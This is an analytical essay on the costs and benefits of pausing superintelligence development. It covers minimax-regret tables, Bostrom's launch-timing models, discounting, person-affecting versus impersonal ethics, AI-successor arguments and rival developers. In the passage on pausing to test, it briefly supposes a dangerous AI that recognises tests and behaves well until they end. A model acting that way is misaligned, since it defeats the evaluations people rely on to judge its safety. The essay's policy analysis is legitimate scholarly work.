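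In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules and 9% chose speed. The question mentioned slower development but no harm from it. The Axios Harris Poll of the same year came closer to naming a forgone benefit, and found that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs.

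That is a large majority, but "breakthroughs" is vague. Someone who pictures a better phone may answer differently from someone who pictures a cure for cancer. The questions also didn't specify the length of the delay or the probability of disaster, so the answers can't be used to work out the highest risk people would accept.

Even a perfectly worded poll would show only that people who want a pause think the risk is higher than they would accept. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 5% and would accept 2%, while another puts it at 70% and would accept 60%. Both want a pause, but if safety research convinced them that the risk was only 10%, the second would want to build and the first would not. To tell these people apart, a pollster would have to ask for both numbers, as in a standard gamble.

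Bostrom lists other reasons why a person's answer may not match their own interest in living longer. An old woman might want to wait for the sake of her grandchildren. Other people care about future generations, hope to profit from AI, or say what they think sounds respectable. Some of these are reasons to adjust the answers before using them in a model that counts only years of life. But concern for grandchildren is not an error, and a public authority that removed it from the answers would no longer be using the preferences of the people it serves.

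An average can't settle the matter either, because people differ so much. Most of Tsevat's patients would give up no more than a month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health, but 25 of them, or 6%, would rather have had two weeks or less in excellent health than a whole year in their current health.

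## Timing models: benefits postponed rather than lost

If a pause is temporary, only the people who die while waiting miss the benefits of advanced AI entirely. The forgone benefit is therefore much smaller than under a permanent pause, and launching too early looks much worse.

### Adding a delay to the regret table

On Bostrom's figures, people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it. Suppose an authority can launch superintelligence now, launch it in five years or never launch it. There are three possible states: the AI is safe both now and in five years, it is fatal now but would be safe after five years of safety research, or it is fatal whenever the authority launches it.

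With a constant mortality hazard of one in forty a year, about 88% of people survive the five-year wait. Each survivor then gets 1,400 years, which averages out to 1,235 years across everyone alive today. The average person also lives 4.7 years during the wait, for a total of about 1,240 years.

| Payoff in years of life per person | Safe now | Fatal now, safe in five years | Fatal whenever launched |
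|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch in five years | 1,240 | 1,240 | 5 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The regrets are as follows.

| Regret in years of life per person | Safe now | Fatal now, safe in five years | Fatal whenever launched | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 1,240 | 40 | 1,240 |
| Launch in five years | 160 | 0 | 35 | 160 |
| Never launch | 1,360 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,360 |

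Minimax regret favours the delay by a wide margin. When the only alternative was never launching, a fatal launch deprived people of their 40 remaining years. With delay as an option, it can deprive them of 1,240, because they would have had most of their long lives if the authority had waited. A large upside therefore counts against rushing as well as against never building, so an argument for speed is incomplete if it compares 1,400 years only with today's 40. If success brought 14,000 years instead of 1,400, the largest regret from launching now would be about 12,360 years, compared with about 1,640 from waiting.

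The table does not account for how likely the delay is to help. If an authority is sure that the AI will be safe in five years but unsure whether it is safe today, waiting has the higher expected value when the chance that the AI is fatal today exceeds about 11%. If one year of research would be enough to make it safe, the threshold is 2.4%.

### A shorter delay reverses a ranking

The next table uses a one-year delay instead of a five-year delay. About 97.5% of people survive the wait, so a safe launch then is worth 1,366 years per person.

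| Regret in years of life per person | Safe now | Fatal now, safe in one year | Fatal whenever launched | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 1,366 | 40 | 1,366 |
| Launch in one year | 34 | 0 | 39 | 39 |
| Never launch | 1,360 | 1,326 | 0 | 1,360 |

Waiting again ranks first, but launching now ranks below never launching. When delay was not an option, launching now ranked far above never launching, with a largest regret of 40 against 1,360. The payoffs of these two acts have not changed. Launching now ranks lower only because the authority could have waited a year and kept nearly everything. The option of any delay shorter than about 14 months reverses the ranking in this way.

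The order of two rejected acts can matter, because an option that the authority rejects can still change what it chooses. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively, and more dangerously, once the pause ends. This suggests a fourth state, in which the AI is safe if launched now but fatal if launched after the delay. The table shows the largest regrets with that state included.

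| Delay on offer | Launch now | Launch after the delay | Never launch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | | 1,360 | Launch now |
| Five years | 1,240 | 1,395 | 1,360 | Launch now |
| One year | 1,366 | 1,399 | 1,360 | Never launch |

The authority never chooses to wait in this table, but having the option to delay by one year makes it switch from launching immediately to never launching, over a difference of six years in 1,360.

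### Does this discredit minimax regret?

Minimax regret here violates a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. In Anderson and Zachary's example, a planner using minimax regret who can carry out building project X, Y or both chooses both. If a third project, Z, is also available, the planner rejects Z but also drops X.

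They also prove that this weakness can be exploited. If an option is the single best one in some state, however unlikely, someone can make it win by adding another option that does extremely well in that state and badly in every other. Anderson and Zachary worry that firms could do this when proposing projects to a public planner. AI companies and campaigners who help draft a list of policies would have the same opportunity.

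Under minimax regret, adding an option can't change the choice between the old ones if some old option does at least as well in every state. For example, adding a five-year delay that also wastes money changes nothing if an ordinary five-year delay is already an option. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this makes the rule immune to decoys, which are inferior options added to make a similar option look better. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this property, a weaker form of independence, as an axiom for a version of minimax regret.

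An assessment of forgone benefits can also reasonably depend to some extent on the available options, because a forgone benefit is whatever one could have had instead. An authority that launches a fatal AI forgoes more if waiting a year would have made the AI safe. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that no fixed ranking can describe a person who minimises regret. One has to know what they would choose from each possible set of options.

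But the choice between launching now and never launching should not depend on a delay that the authority has already rejected. This dependence is a defect in the rule, and makes it unreliable when the largest regrets are close together. The three-state result is more robust, because any delay of up to about 29 years beats launching now if it is long enough to make the AI safe. An authority should list only pauses it could enforce and end, then check whether adding or removing one changes its choice.

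Measuring regret against the median payoff available in a state, instead of the best, helps a little. Anderson and Zachary find that this measure is harder to manipulate. In both three-state tables it keeps launching now ahead of never launching. However, it no longer measures the whole benefit that an act gives up. They also prove that a rule based on ordinary regret satisfies the independence principle only if it minimises expected cost under some set of probabilities. An authority that wants to avoid the problem entirely therefore needs probabilities, which minimax regret was supposed to make unnecessary.

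### Ordinary deaths against falling risk

Bostrom's timing model uses probabilities. It starts with a probability p₀ that the AI would kill everyone if launched today, and assumes that safety research removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk each year. With m₀ and m₁ again as the mortality hazards before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), the expected remaining years of life from launching after t years are

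E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁,

where r = −ln(1 − g). The first part is the time people live while they wait. The second is the share of people still alive, times the probability that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The delay that makes the total largest is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Under the formula, the launch waits until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life, and these losses cancel the gain. A 50% starting risk takes about nine years to fall to 18.6%, and a 20% starting risk takes about eight months.

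| Wait | Risk at launch, starting from 50% | Expected years of life | Risk at launch, starting from 20% | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 | 20% | 1,120 |
| 1 year | 45% | 752 | 18% | 1,121 |
| 5 years | 30% | 875 | 12% | 1,094 |
| 9 years | 19% | 909 | 8% | 1,039 |
| 20 years | 6% | 813 | 2% | 844 |

With a 20% starting risk, the exact launch date hardly matters at first. The best delay adds less than a year of expected life compared with launching at once, and waiting five years loses only 26 years of expected life. With a 50% starting risk, launching at once loses about 210 years of expected life compared with waiting nine years.

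The best delay also depends on how quickly research lowers the risk. These are the results for a 50% starting risk.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

When safety work progresses quickly, it is soon finished. When it progresses very slowly, waiting achieves so little that the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. A reader's comment, *The go/no-go model is not meant to show*, discusses the 5% row, in which the launch carries a 32% risk of extinction and life expectancy is 774 years. The comment compares this to working out the best time to do something horrible. That is a fair reaction to treating the result as a policy, though Bostrom denies that it is one.

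Larger benefits from advanced AI do little to justify an earlier launch. Bostrom shows that even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at once when the risk is high and falling. If the risk falls by 10% a year, an infinitely good future would raise the risk level at which waiting stops from 18.6% to only 19.2%. When the benefits are already enormous, the main concern is living to receive them, and people could die either during the wait or because of the launch.

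### The death rate in the model is too high

A constant one-in-forty annual risk of death gives the right average remaining lifespan but too many deaths in the early years. It implies that 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year of a pause. The actual toll is about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the population, because most people are not old.

The overly high death rate in Bostrom's model matters little if the choice is between launching now and never launching, but it matters a great deal for a short pause. At the actual death rate, a one-year delay of an AI that was already safe would lose about 10 years of life per person instead of 34. With risk falling by 10% a year, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the risk fell to 6.2%, instead of 18.6%. The best delay would then be about eleven years instead of eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and nearly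 twenty years instead of nine from 50%. The eleven- and twenty-year figures are somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, Bostrom's model makes short pauses look about three times as deadly as they would be.

The average also hides differences between people. Under Bostrom's formula, with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left does best if the launch comes after about four months, while someone with sixty years left does best if it comes after almost thirteen years. Bostrom argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, should favour an earlier date, because the worst off have less to lose and often less time to wait. Concern for grandchildren favours a later date, but he thinks young people's concern for their grandparents may roughly cancel it out.

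### When to pause

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself instead of only weaker predecessors, run it under restrictions, and use it to help with their work. He supposes that progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, then roughly as slow as before for several years, and finally slower still.

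Suppose a system is ready to launch with a 20% risk, and that the risk falls at a yearly rate of 90% for three months, 50% for the following year and 5% after that. A pause of 15 months cuts the risk to 5.6%. Under the formula, it is then best to launch, because at 5% a year waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 32%. If the risk had also been falling at 5% a year before the system existed, a 15-month pause then would have cut it only from 20% to 18.8%. These invented rates illustrate Bostrom's finding that a short pause adds the most safety late in development. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts months or a few years.

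In some scenarios, speeding up the earlier stages is optimal in the model because it brings this productive period sooner. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice is risky because, if the burst of progress does not come, the world will have a dangerous system and will have had less time for research beforehand.

It also assumes that AI endangers everyone only at launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models danger from operating a system, which builds up month by month, as well as danger from moving to a stronger one. A lab that saves its pause for the end faces the earlier risks with less protection, and the pause is no help if a catastrophe happens before it. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons carry over to later systems, research done early protects against more of the danger. Gan accepts that later research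 may be more productive and that early lessons may lose their value, so which timing is better depends on facts that nobody has yet.

### Pausing until the tests improve

Researchers can also use a pause to learn how dangerous a system is. In another version of his model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows the risk when the system becomes ready. The risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. A system with a risk of 30% fails the test 30% of the time.

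Research lowers the average risk from 50% to 40% by the first test. By Bayes' rule, a pass then lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. A second pass, after more research, lowers it to 13%. The best policy is therefore to reconsider after each test, launching fairly soon after repeated passes and waiting longer after failures. Bostrom finds that the expected delay is usually short, but longer for systems that start out very dangerous.

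In the regret table, testing makes a delay more attractive. The authority launches after five years even if the AI is fatal whenever launched. With reliable tests it could find this out and never launch, which would eliminate its regret of 35 years in that column. But Bostrom's tests are too weak to reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be even less useful if a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They are also useless if the people in charge have already decided to launch.

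### Other models of a temporary pause

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites as a predecessor, is about the survival of humanity and does not count individual years of life. In this model, waiting is dangerous because something other than AI, such as a nuclear war, might destroy humanity first. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly risk from these other dangers.

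Because ordinary deaths don't count, the recommended delays are much longer. If the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, launching makes sense only once AI risk is below about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that means waiting 38 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's model. If the other dangers come to 1% a year, the wait is about 17 years, so someone who thinks the world is already very dangerous has reason to launch sooner.

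Houlden's extension of Jones's model counts income instead of years of life. The yearly risk of extinction is again 1% and ordinary growth 2%, but consumption now grows by 30% a year while the AI runs. A six-month pause reduces the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%.

In the cases Houlden tries, this pause improves welfare only if extra income loses value slowly and either the risk falls by the larger amount or the planner has a low discount rate. The largest gain is 3.27%. In the other cases, the pause reduces welfare because it postpones growth. A pause helps little if extra income loses value quickly, because the planner would run the AI only briefly anyway. In the simple version of the model, with Jones's curvature of 2, the planner stops running the AI after about five years, at a total risk of roughly 5%. Cutting that risk by a tenth lowers it by only half a percentage point.

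Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile in only a few cases, including a 5-year pause and a 13-year pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a warning that the code had sometimes missed the best pause, and that a corrected version finds worthwhile pauses for some settings. The published lengths are therefore unreliable. The model leaves out any cures the AI might bring, so it counts no deaths from delaying them.

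### Does safety improve during a pause?

All these models assume that waiting makes AI safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of competing developers, also assumes that more time for safety research always raises the chance of a good outcome, with diminishing returns. The assumption is reasonable, but the best length of delay depends on how much waiting helps. In Bostrom's formula, with a 50% starting risk, waiting is worthwhile only if research removes more than about 2.3% of the remaining risk each year.

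Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The numbers in use are judgements. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and derives the productivity of research from that. Varying this assumption moves the risk under one of the paper's policies between 43% and 58%. If the same yearly rate of improvement continued, Bostrom's formula would recommend waiting almost five years, until the risk was below 4%, but that result is only as reliable as the assumed drop from 75% to 40%.

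How much a pause improves safety depends on how companies use their computing power during it, not just on how long it lasts. Gan examines a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that would stop companies from improving their most advanced models and have them use all their computing power to serve customers. In Gan's model, this produces no new safety knowledge because no computing power goes to safety research. A pause of the same length that moves the freed computing power into safety research does produce some.

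Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1% and to delay development by no more than a year. At full speed, development in the model takes 18 months and has a 75% risk of catastrophe. Without protection, the final system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity the model assumes, and the whole task takes about 17 months. A one-year delay gives the regulator 30 months in total, so it can keep both promises only if productivity is at least 57% of the assumed figure.

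If research is productive enough, the forgone benefits can be modest. In one of Gan's policies, a lab spends the first months entirely on safety and then repeats the development it would have done anyway. Because its computing power keeps growing, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of that power for the development, instead of half, and can use some of the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which such a policy can keep both promises, the risk falls from 75% to 8%. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services, including all of it in the first two years. That figure excludes deaths that a faster launch might have prevented.

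Bostrom fears that a pause that comes too early and seems pointless will make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. He also worries that a short pause could become permanent because there is always a reason to wait a little longer. In his model, delaying an already safe AI by one year has a regret of 34 years per person. If the authority renews the delay every year, the regret climbs towards 1,360 years, the same as for never launching.

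## Discount rates and the interests of future people

In Bostrom's simplest models, a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as a year of life now. Most of the 1,360 years forgone under a permanent pause are centuries away, so the forgone benefit is much smaller if later years count for less. The size of the benefit also depends on whose interests the authority counts, because most of the people who could ever live have not been born.

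### Impatience and the chance of death

People value later benefits less because they might die before the benefits arrive, or be richer by then and need them less. They may also care less about a benefit just because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. Bostrom uses the discount rate (ρ) for pure time preference alone, because his models already include the chance of dying as the mortality hazard.

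Mortality and discounting have the same mathematical effect on the value of remaining life. With a constant mortality hazard m and a discount rate ρ, remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) discounted years. If ρ is zero, this is 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. A cure for ageing would lower m, but the models keep ρ, which measures how impatient people are, the same however long they live.

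Using a discount rate that already includes mortality as ρ counts the risk of death twice. Suppose someone discounts later years by 4%, of which 2.5 points reflect the chance of dying and 1.5 points are impatience. Under minimax regret, an authority that entered 4% as ρ, on top of the mortality hazard, would pause permanently, while one that entered the correct 1.5% would build.

### The discount rate that reverses the choice

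The table compares launching now with never launching, for Bostrom's low, medium and high discount rates. The payoff of disaster is still zero.

| Discount rate | Status quo (discounted years) | Success (discounted years) | Forgone benefit B | Catastrophic loss L | Risk cutoff | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 1,360 | 40 | 97% | Build |
| 1.5% | 25 | 63.6 | 38.6 | 25 | 61% | Build |
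| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 14.4 | 18.2 | 44% | Pause |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 | 13.3 | 32% | Pause |

The choice reverses at a discount rate of about 2.4%, where success is worth twice the status quo. Above that rate, longer lives cannot reverse it again. At 3%, even someone who never died would have 33.3 discounted years, and the first century provides more than 95% of the value of a 1,400-year life.

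The threshold depends partly on the assumption of a constant mortality hazard, which overstates how many people die early. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, the status quo would be worth more and the choice would reverse at about 1.6%. The true threshold probably lies between these two values. An authority that puts the risk at 10% and maximises expected value would build in every row, so the discount rate matters much less to its decision.

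The pause also loses its advantage if AI makes life better as well as longer. If a year after superintelligence is twice as good as a year now, success at a 3% discount rate is worth 65.1 discounted years. B rises to 46.9, L stays at 18.2, and minimax regret again favours building. This holds at every discount rate, because success is always worth more than twice the status quo.

At a discount rate of 3%, a much smaller improvement in life, about 12%, would be enough. The hospital patients in Tsevat's study gave answers implying that perfect health would make a year about 24% better, which raises the threshold discount rate from 2.4% to 3.9%. Impatience is therefore a weak argument for a permanent pause unless one also thinks AI would hardly improve daily life.

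### Impatience can bring the launch forward

If the authority can launch later instead of never, impatience has two opposite effects. It makes a long life less valuable, which is a reason for caution, but it also makes waiting for a better life more costly. In Bostrom's timing model with discounting, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to

risk cutoff × (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

where m₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. As ρ rises, the cutoff falls but the fraction grows. These are the results for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

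| Discount rate | Risk at launch, life equally good | Best wait | Risk at launch, life twice as good | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 18.9% | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 16.7% | 10.4 years | 22.1% | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 15.1% | 11.3 years | 24.7% | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 13.5% | 12.5 years | 27.5% | 5.7 years |

Bostrom reports the same pattern. If AI only lengthens life, discounting always postpones the launch, but if AI also improves life enough, discounting brings the launch forward. With risk falling by 10% a year, the switch happens when life after the launch is about 23% better. That is almost exactly the improvement the hospital patients' answers imply for perfect health, so nobody can be confident whether discounting favors a later or an earlier launch.

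Discounting also weakens the earlier finding that larger benefits do little to justify an earlier launch. At a 3% discount rate, assuming an infinitely good future raises the acceptable risk at launch from 15.1% to 34.3%. Without discounting, the same assumption raises it by less than one percentage point.

Bostrom notes that even if people stopped dying altogether, launching without an extremely long delay might still be optimal, provided that it would make life better and people discount the future. Under the formula, with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good afterwards, the authority would launch at a risk of about 11%. It would risk the lives of people who were in no other danger, because they would rather have a better life sooner. An individual might make that choice, but it is hard to see how a government could defend making it for everyone.

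People also often discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who hesitates to enter cold water, whose behaviour would imply a discount rate of about 50% a minute. An authority with this kind of impatience might keep planning a launch for the following year and postponing it when the day came, which could produce a permanent pause that nobody had planned. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries about it more if one country or international body controls the launch.

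### Jones's results at a low discount rate

Jones subtracts the birth rate from the rate at which people discount the future, so his discount rate is negative when the birth rate is higher. His main results use 1%, and he also tries −0.45%. The table shows the results for infinite consumption when the curvature of utility over income is 2.

| | Discount rate net of births: 1% | Discount rate net of births: −0.45% |
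|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 325 | 1,234 |
| Infinite consumption | 350 | 1,273 |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 467 | 14,000 |
| Cutoff without lower mortality | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Cutoff with half the mortality | 30.4% | 91.2% |

If AI does not lower mortality, a planner who cares more about the future is more cautious. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people close to the ceiling on utility within a couple of centuries, so infinite wealth mainly improves the time before then, while extinction also removes all the later centuries. Giving those centuries more weight raises the forgone benefit from 25 to 39 and the catastrophic loss from 325 to 1,234. If the planner did not discount at all, no risk would be worth taking.

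Lower mortality has the opposite effect because its benefits build up over time. At the lower discount rate, the weight of each successive year shrinks by 0.55% without AI, but by only 0.05% if AI halves mortality. One unit of utility a year then adds up to 2,000 with AI, compared with 182 without it. Jones concludes that people who care about the distant future may accept a very large risk for longer lives.

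The 91.2% is much less reliable than this general conclusion. With a fixed birth rate, halving mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years, there would be about 150 times as many people as without AI. The cutoff was only 50% in Jones's simpler example with a constant number of births, so faster population growth seems to explain much of the difference, although he says it is not important. The cutoff is also very sensitive to the discount rate. It would be 84% if the rate were −0.4% instead of −0.45%.

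### Delays on behalf of people not yet born

Jones's planner counts future people but usually discounts their lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers delay from the standpoint of standard utilitarians, who want the largest total well-being and count everyone equally, whenever they live. Very advanced technology could let an enormous number of people live happily across the part of the universe that humanity can reach, so every year of delay in developing it loses an enormous number of good lives.

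Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. In his 2003 paper, he estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For example, if the future civilisation would last a billion years and every year would be equally good, a one-point cut in the risk would be worth one percent of that time, or 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

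The argument does not support a permanent pause. Bostrom wanted to maximise the chance that people eventually spread through the universe, so never developing the technology they need would be as great a loss as extinction. On this view, a permanent pause on AI would be harmless only if people could spread through the universe without advanced AI.

Almost any pure time preference defeats the argument for very long delays. If the authority discounts later lives by only 0.1% a year, a one-percentage-point cut in a small risk justifies a delay of about ten years, and at 3% it justifies about four months. People's impatience about their own lives is a poor reason to use such a rate here. Someone who prefers a treat today to one next year is choosing for themselves, but an authority that discounts at 3% a year would count a person born a century from now as one-twentieth of a person born today,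 which I think is much harder to justify.

The argument has other weak points. It assumes that twice as many galaxies full of people are twice as good, and that the people who die during the delay are no greater loss than the same number of people who never come to exist. It also assumes that a delay doesn't affect how good the later civilisation will be, but after ten million years our descendants might care about very different things. Pauses of five or ten years mostly avoid this last problem.

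### AI successors

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his case for faster AI development on benefits to the billions of people alive today, who he thinks would get better medicine and much higher incomes. He adds that people rarely consider the next few billion years when they discuss anything other than AI.

Barnett has also argued that the case for very long delays does not carry over from other disasters to AI. A large asteroid could destroy all complex life, whereas an AI that killed everyone would still exist, and it or its successors might build a civilisation across the galaxy. If those AIs had good lives, an impartial utilitarian should count them too. In his view, people who treat human extinction as the loss of all future value are favouring their own species. Barnett accepts that extinction would be terrible for the people who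 died, but he compares it to each generation replacing the last.

The argument works only if the future of AI successors would be worth at least very nearly as much as a human one. If it were worth 99% as much, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would still justify a delay of 100,000 years under the billion-year assumption. A ten-year pause that cut risk by the same amount would be a mistake only if the successors' future were worth at least 99.9999% as much as ours.

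Barnett replies that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one. It could be far better, so its expected value might equal or exceed ours. Human extinction would then not be a loss on the impersonal view, and the interests of people alive today would decide the matter. But uncertainty does not make the two futures equal on average. If there is an even chance that the AIs would feel nothing, then in the case where they did have feelings, they would need to live twice as well as humans, or be twice as numerous, for the expected values to match.

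Critics reply that children share much of their parents' culture and biology, so a new human generation is likely to preserve more of what people value than an AI that killed them. Barnett thinks this is unclear, because companies will train the AIs on human data. He concedes that a utilitarian could argue for delay by showing that such AIs would be unconscious or would cause great suffering, but he thinks supporters of delay seldom make this case explicitly. His complaint is reasonable, but anyone who argues that AI successors would make extinction less serious also needs evidence.

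### The dispute over counting only living people

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. It also sets aside the moral status of digital minds, so it doesn't address Barnett's argument. The change of focus surprised readers who knew *Astronomical Waste*.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability. Bostrom can reach alarming conclusions about launching superintelligence, then say that they follow only from the person-affecting view. Häggström argues that a researcher is responsible for which questions he answers first, especially if a disaster might come before he gets to the others.

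The charge is partly fair. The paper's title mentions "existing people", and its text says that it implies no particular policy. But its conclusion says that superintelligence should be compared to surgery, not Russian roulette, without repeating that this depends on whose interests count. If future people count, the surgery also affects the patient's descendants.

Häggström's second objection applies even if only living people matter. The models measure how long and how well people live, but people also have preferences about what happens after they die. Häggström cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculations leave this out. Bostrom does discuss concern for children and grandchildren, but only for those who already exist.

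Häggström also wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for unanimity because he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. In a later reply to readers, Bostrom said that the patient in his surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that a risk analysis can inform whoever decides. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it does not settle who may act on it. A majority vote would also exclude future people.

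Bostrom told the same readers that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct or endorse it overall. He thinks it might be one part of a more complicated view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. He compared this to a moral parliament, in which several ethical theories each hold some seats. He had already written several papers from the impersonal view, which he thinks is even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing distant harms, and often leave debts to later generations.

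One reader thought the person-affecting view too implausible to be worth studying, because earlier generations could have used it to justify risking the existence of everyone who came after them. Suppose people a thousand years ago had 30 years left on average and were offered a gamble with a 5% chance of 1,400 more years and a 95% chance of extinction. The gamble offered 70 years on average, so on a simple count of life-years they should have taken it, and people alive today would probably never have existed. This is a strong objection to using the view alone, but a weaker one to giving it some of the seats in a moral parliament.

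It is hard to establish how much ordinary people care about humanity's survival. In the same discussion, Barnett (posting as MatthewJBar) cited Schubert and colleagues' finding that people do not at first consider extinction uniquely bad. He left out that more people considered it uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

Barnett has also described two imaginary futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone has two miserable years and a painful death before new humans replace them. He is probably right that most people would prefer the first, but the second is so unpleasant for the living that the choice reveals little about how much people value humanity's survival. One of Bostrom's critics offers a better test, asking how bad it would be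 if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out happy lives. The critic expects almost any politician to call that a catastrophe, although it would not shorten the life of anyone alive.

### How the regrets change

The next table again compares launching now, launching in five years and never launching. For the impersonal view, it assumes that humanity would flourish for a billion years with safe superintelligence and for a million without it. It applies no discount to future years on either view.

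| Regret | Person-affecting view (years of life per living person) | Impersonal view (years of civilisation) |
|---|---|---|
| Never launching, if AI is safe now | 1,360 | 999 million |
| Launching in five years, if AI is safe now | 160 | 5 |
| Launching now, if AI is fatal now but safe in five years | 1,240 | 1 billion |
| Launching now, if AI is fatal whenever launched | 40 | 1 million |

Minimax regret favours launching in five years on both views, but the impersonal view gives a stronger reason to wait. If five years of research is sure to make the AI safe, a one-in-200-million chance that launching today would be fatal is enough to justify waiting under the impersonal view, whereas the person-affecting view requires a chance of about 11%.

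If the authority can only launch now or never, minimax regret favours launching on both views, since the largest regrets are then in the first and last rows. This result depends on the guess that humanity would last only a million years without AI. If people could build the same billion-year civilisation by other means a few centuries later, the regret from never launching would be only those few centuries, while a fatal launch would still lose everything. The impersonal view would then favour a permanent pause by a huge margin.

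In a forum exchange with Barnett, a supporter of slowing AI accepted that if future lives are given no weight, a pause must cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point for each year it lasts to be justified. This is far above the earlier figure of 0.08 points because it is based on AI preventing every death, instead of 10% of them.

Discounting the future can raise the risk reduction needed to justify a pause. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after AI is launched, a pause has to cut a small risk by about 2.2 percentage points a year, because it also postpones the better life for everyone who survives. If AI only lengthened life, the required cut would be about 0.7 points a year with or without discounting.

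On the impersonal view, the required cut is one in a billion a year. If an authority gave both views equal weight and treated a successful future as equally valuable on each, the required cut would be roughly half a percentage point a year, half of what the person-affecting view alone requires. If the authority instead added up lives, future people would so outnumber the living that even a 1% weight on the impersonal view would decide the result.

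## When a rival develops AI during the pause

The calculations so far assume that a pause stops AI development everywhere. If one country stops and another carries on, superintelligence may arrive anyway, a few years later and from a different developer. The country that pauses then gives up fewer benefits than the earlier tables show, but its pause also prevents less harm.

### Both regrets shrink

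Suppose an authority can either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. If it never does, a rival will launch its own in five years.

If both AIs would be safe and the rival shares the benefits, staying out only delays those benefits. On Bostrom's figures, people would get about 1,240 years each instead of 1,400, so the forgone benefit is 160 years, compared with 1,360 if nobody else ever launched. If both AIs would be fatal, staying out would delay everyone's death but not prevent it. The average person would live for 4.7 years of the five-year delay, so the catastrophic loss from launching is about 5 years, compared with 40 without a rival.

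If a rival's AI would be exactly as safe or as dangerous as the paused one, both regrets shrink to about 12% of their former size, because 12% of people die of ordinary causes during five years in Bostrom's model. Since both shrink by the same proportion, the risk cutoff stays at 97%. The rival makes the decision matter much less but doesn't change which choice is better.

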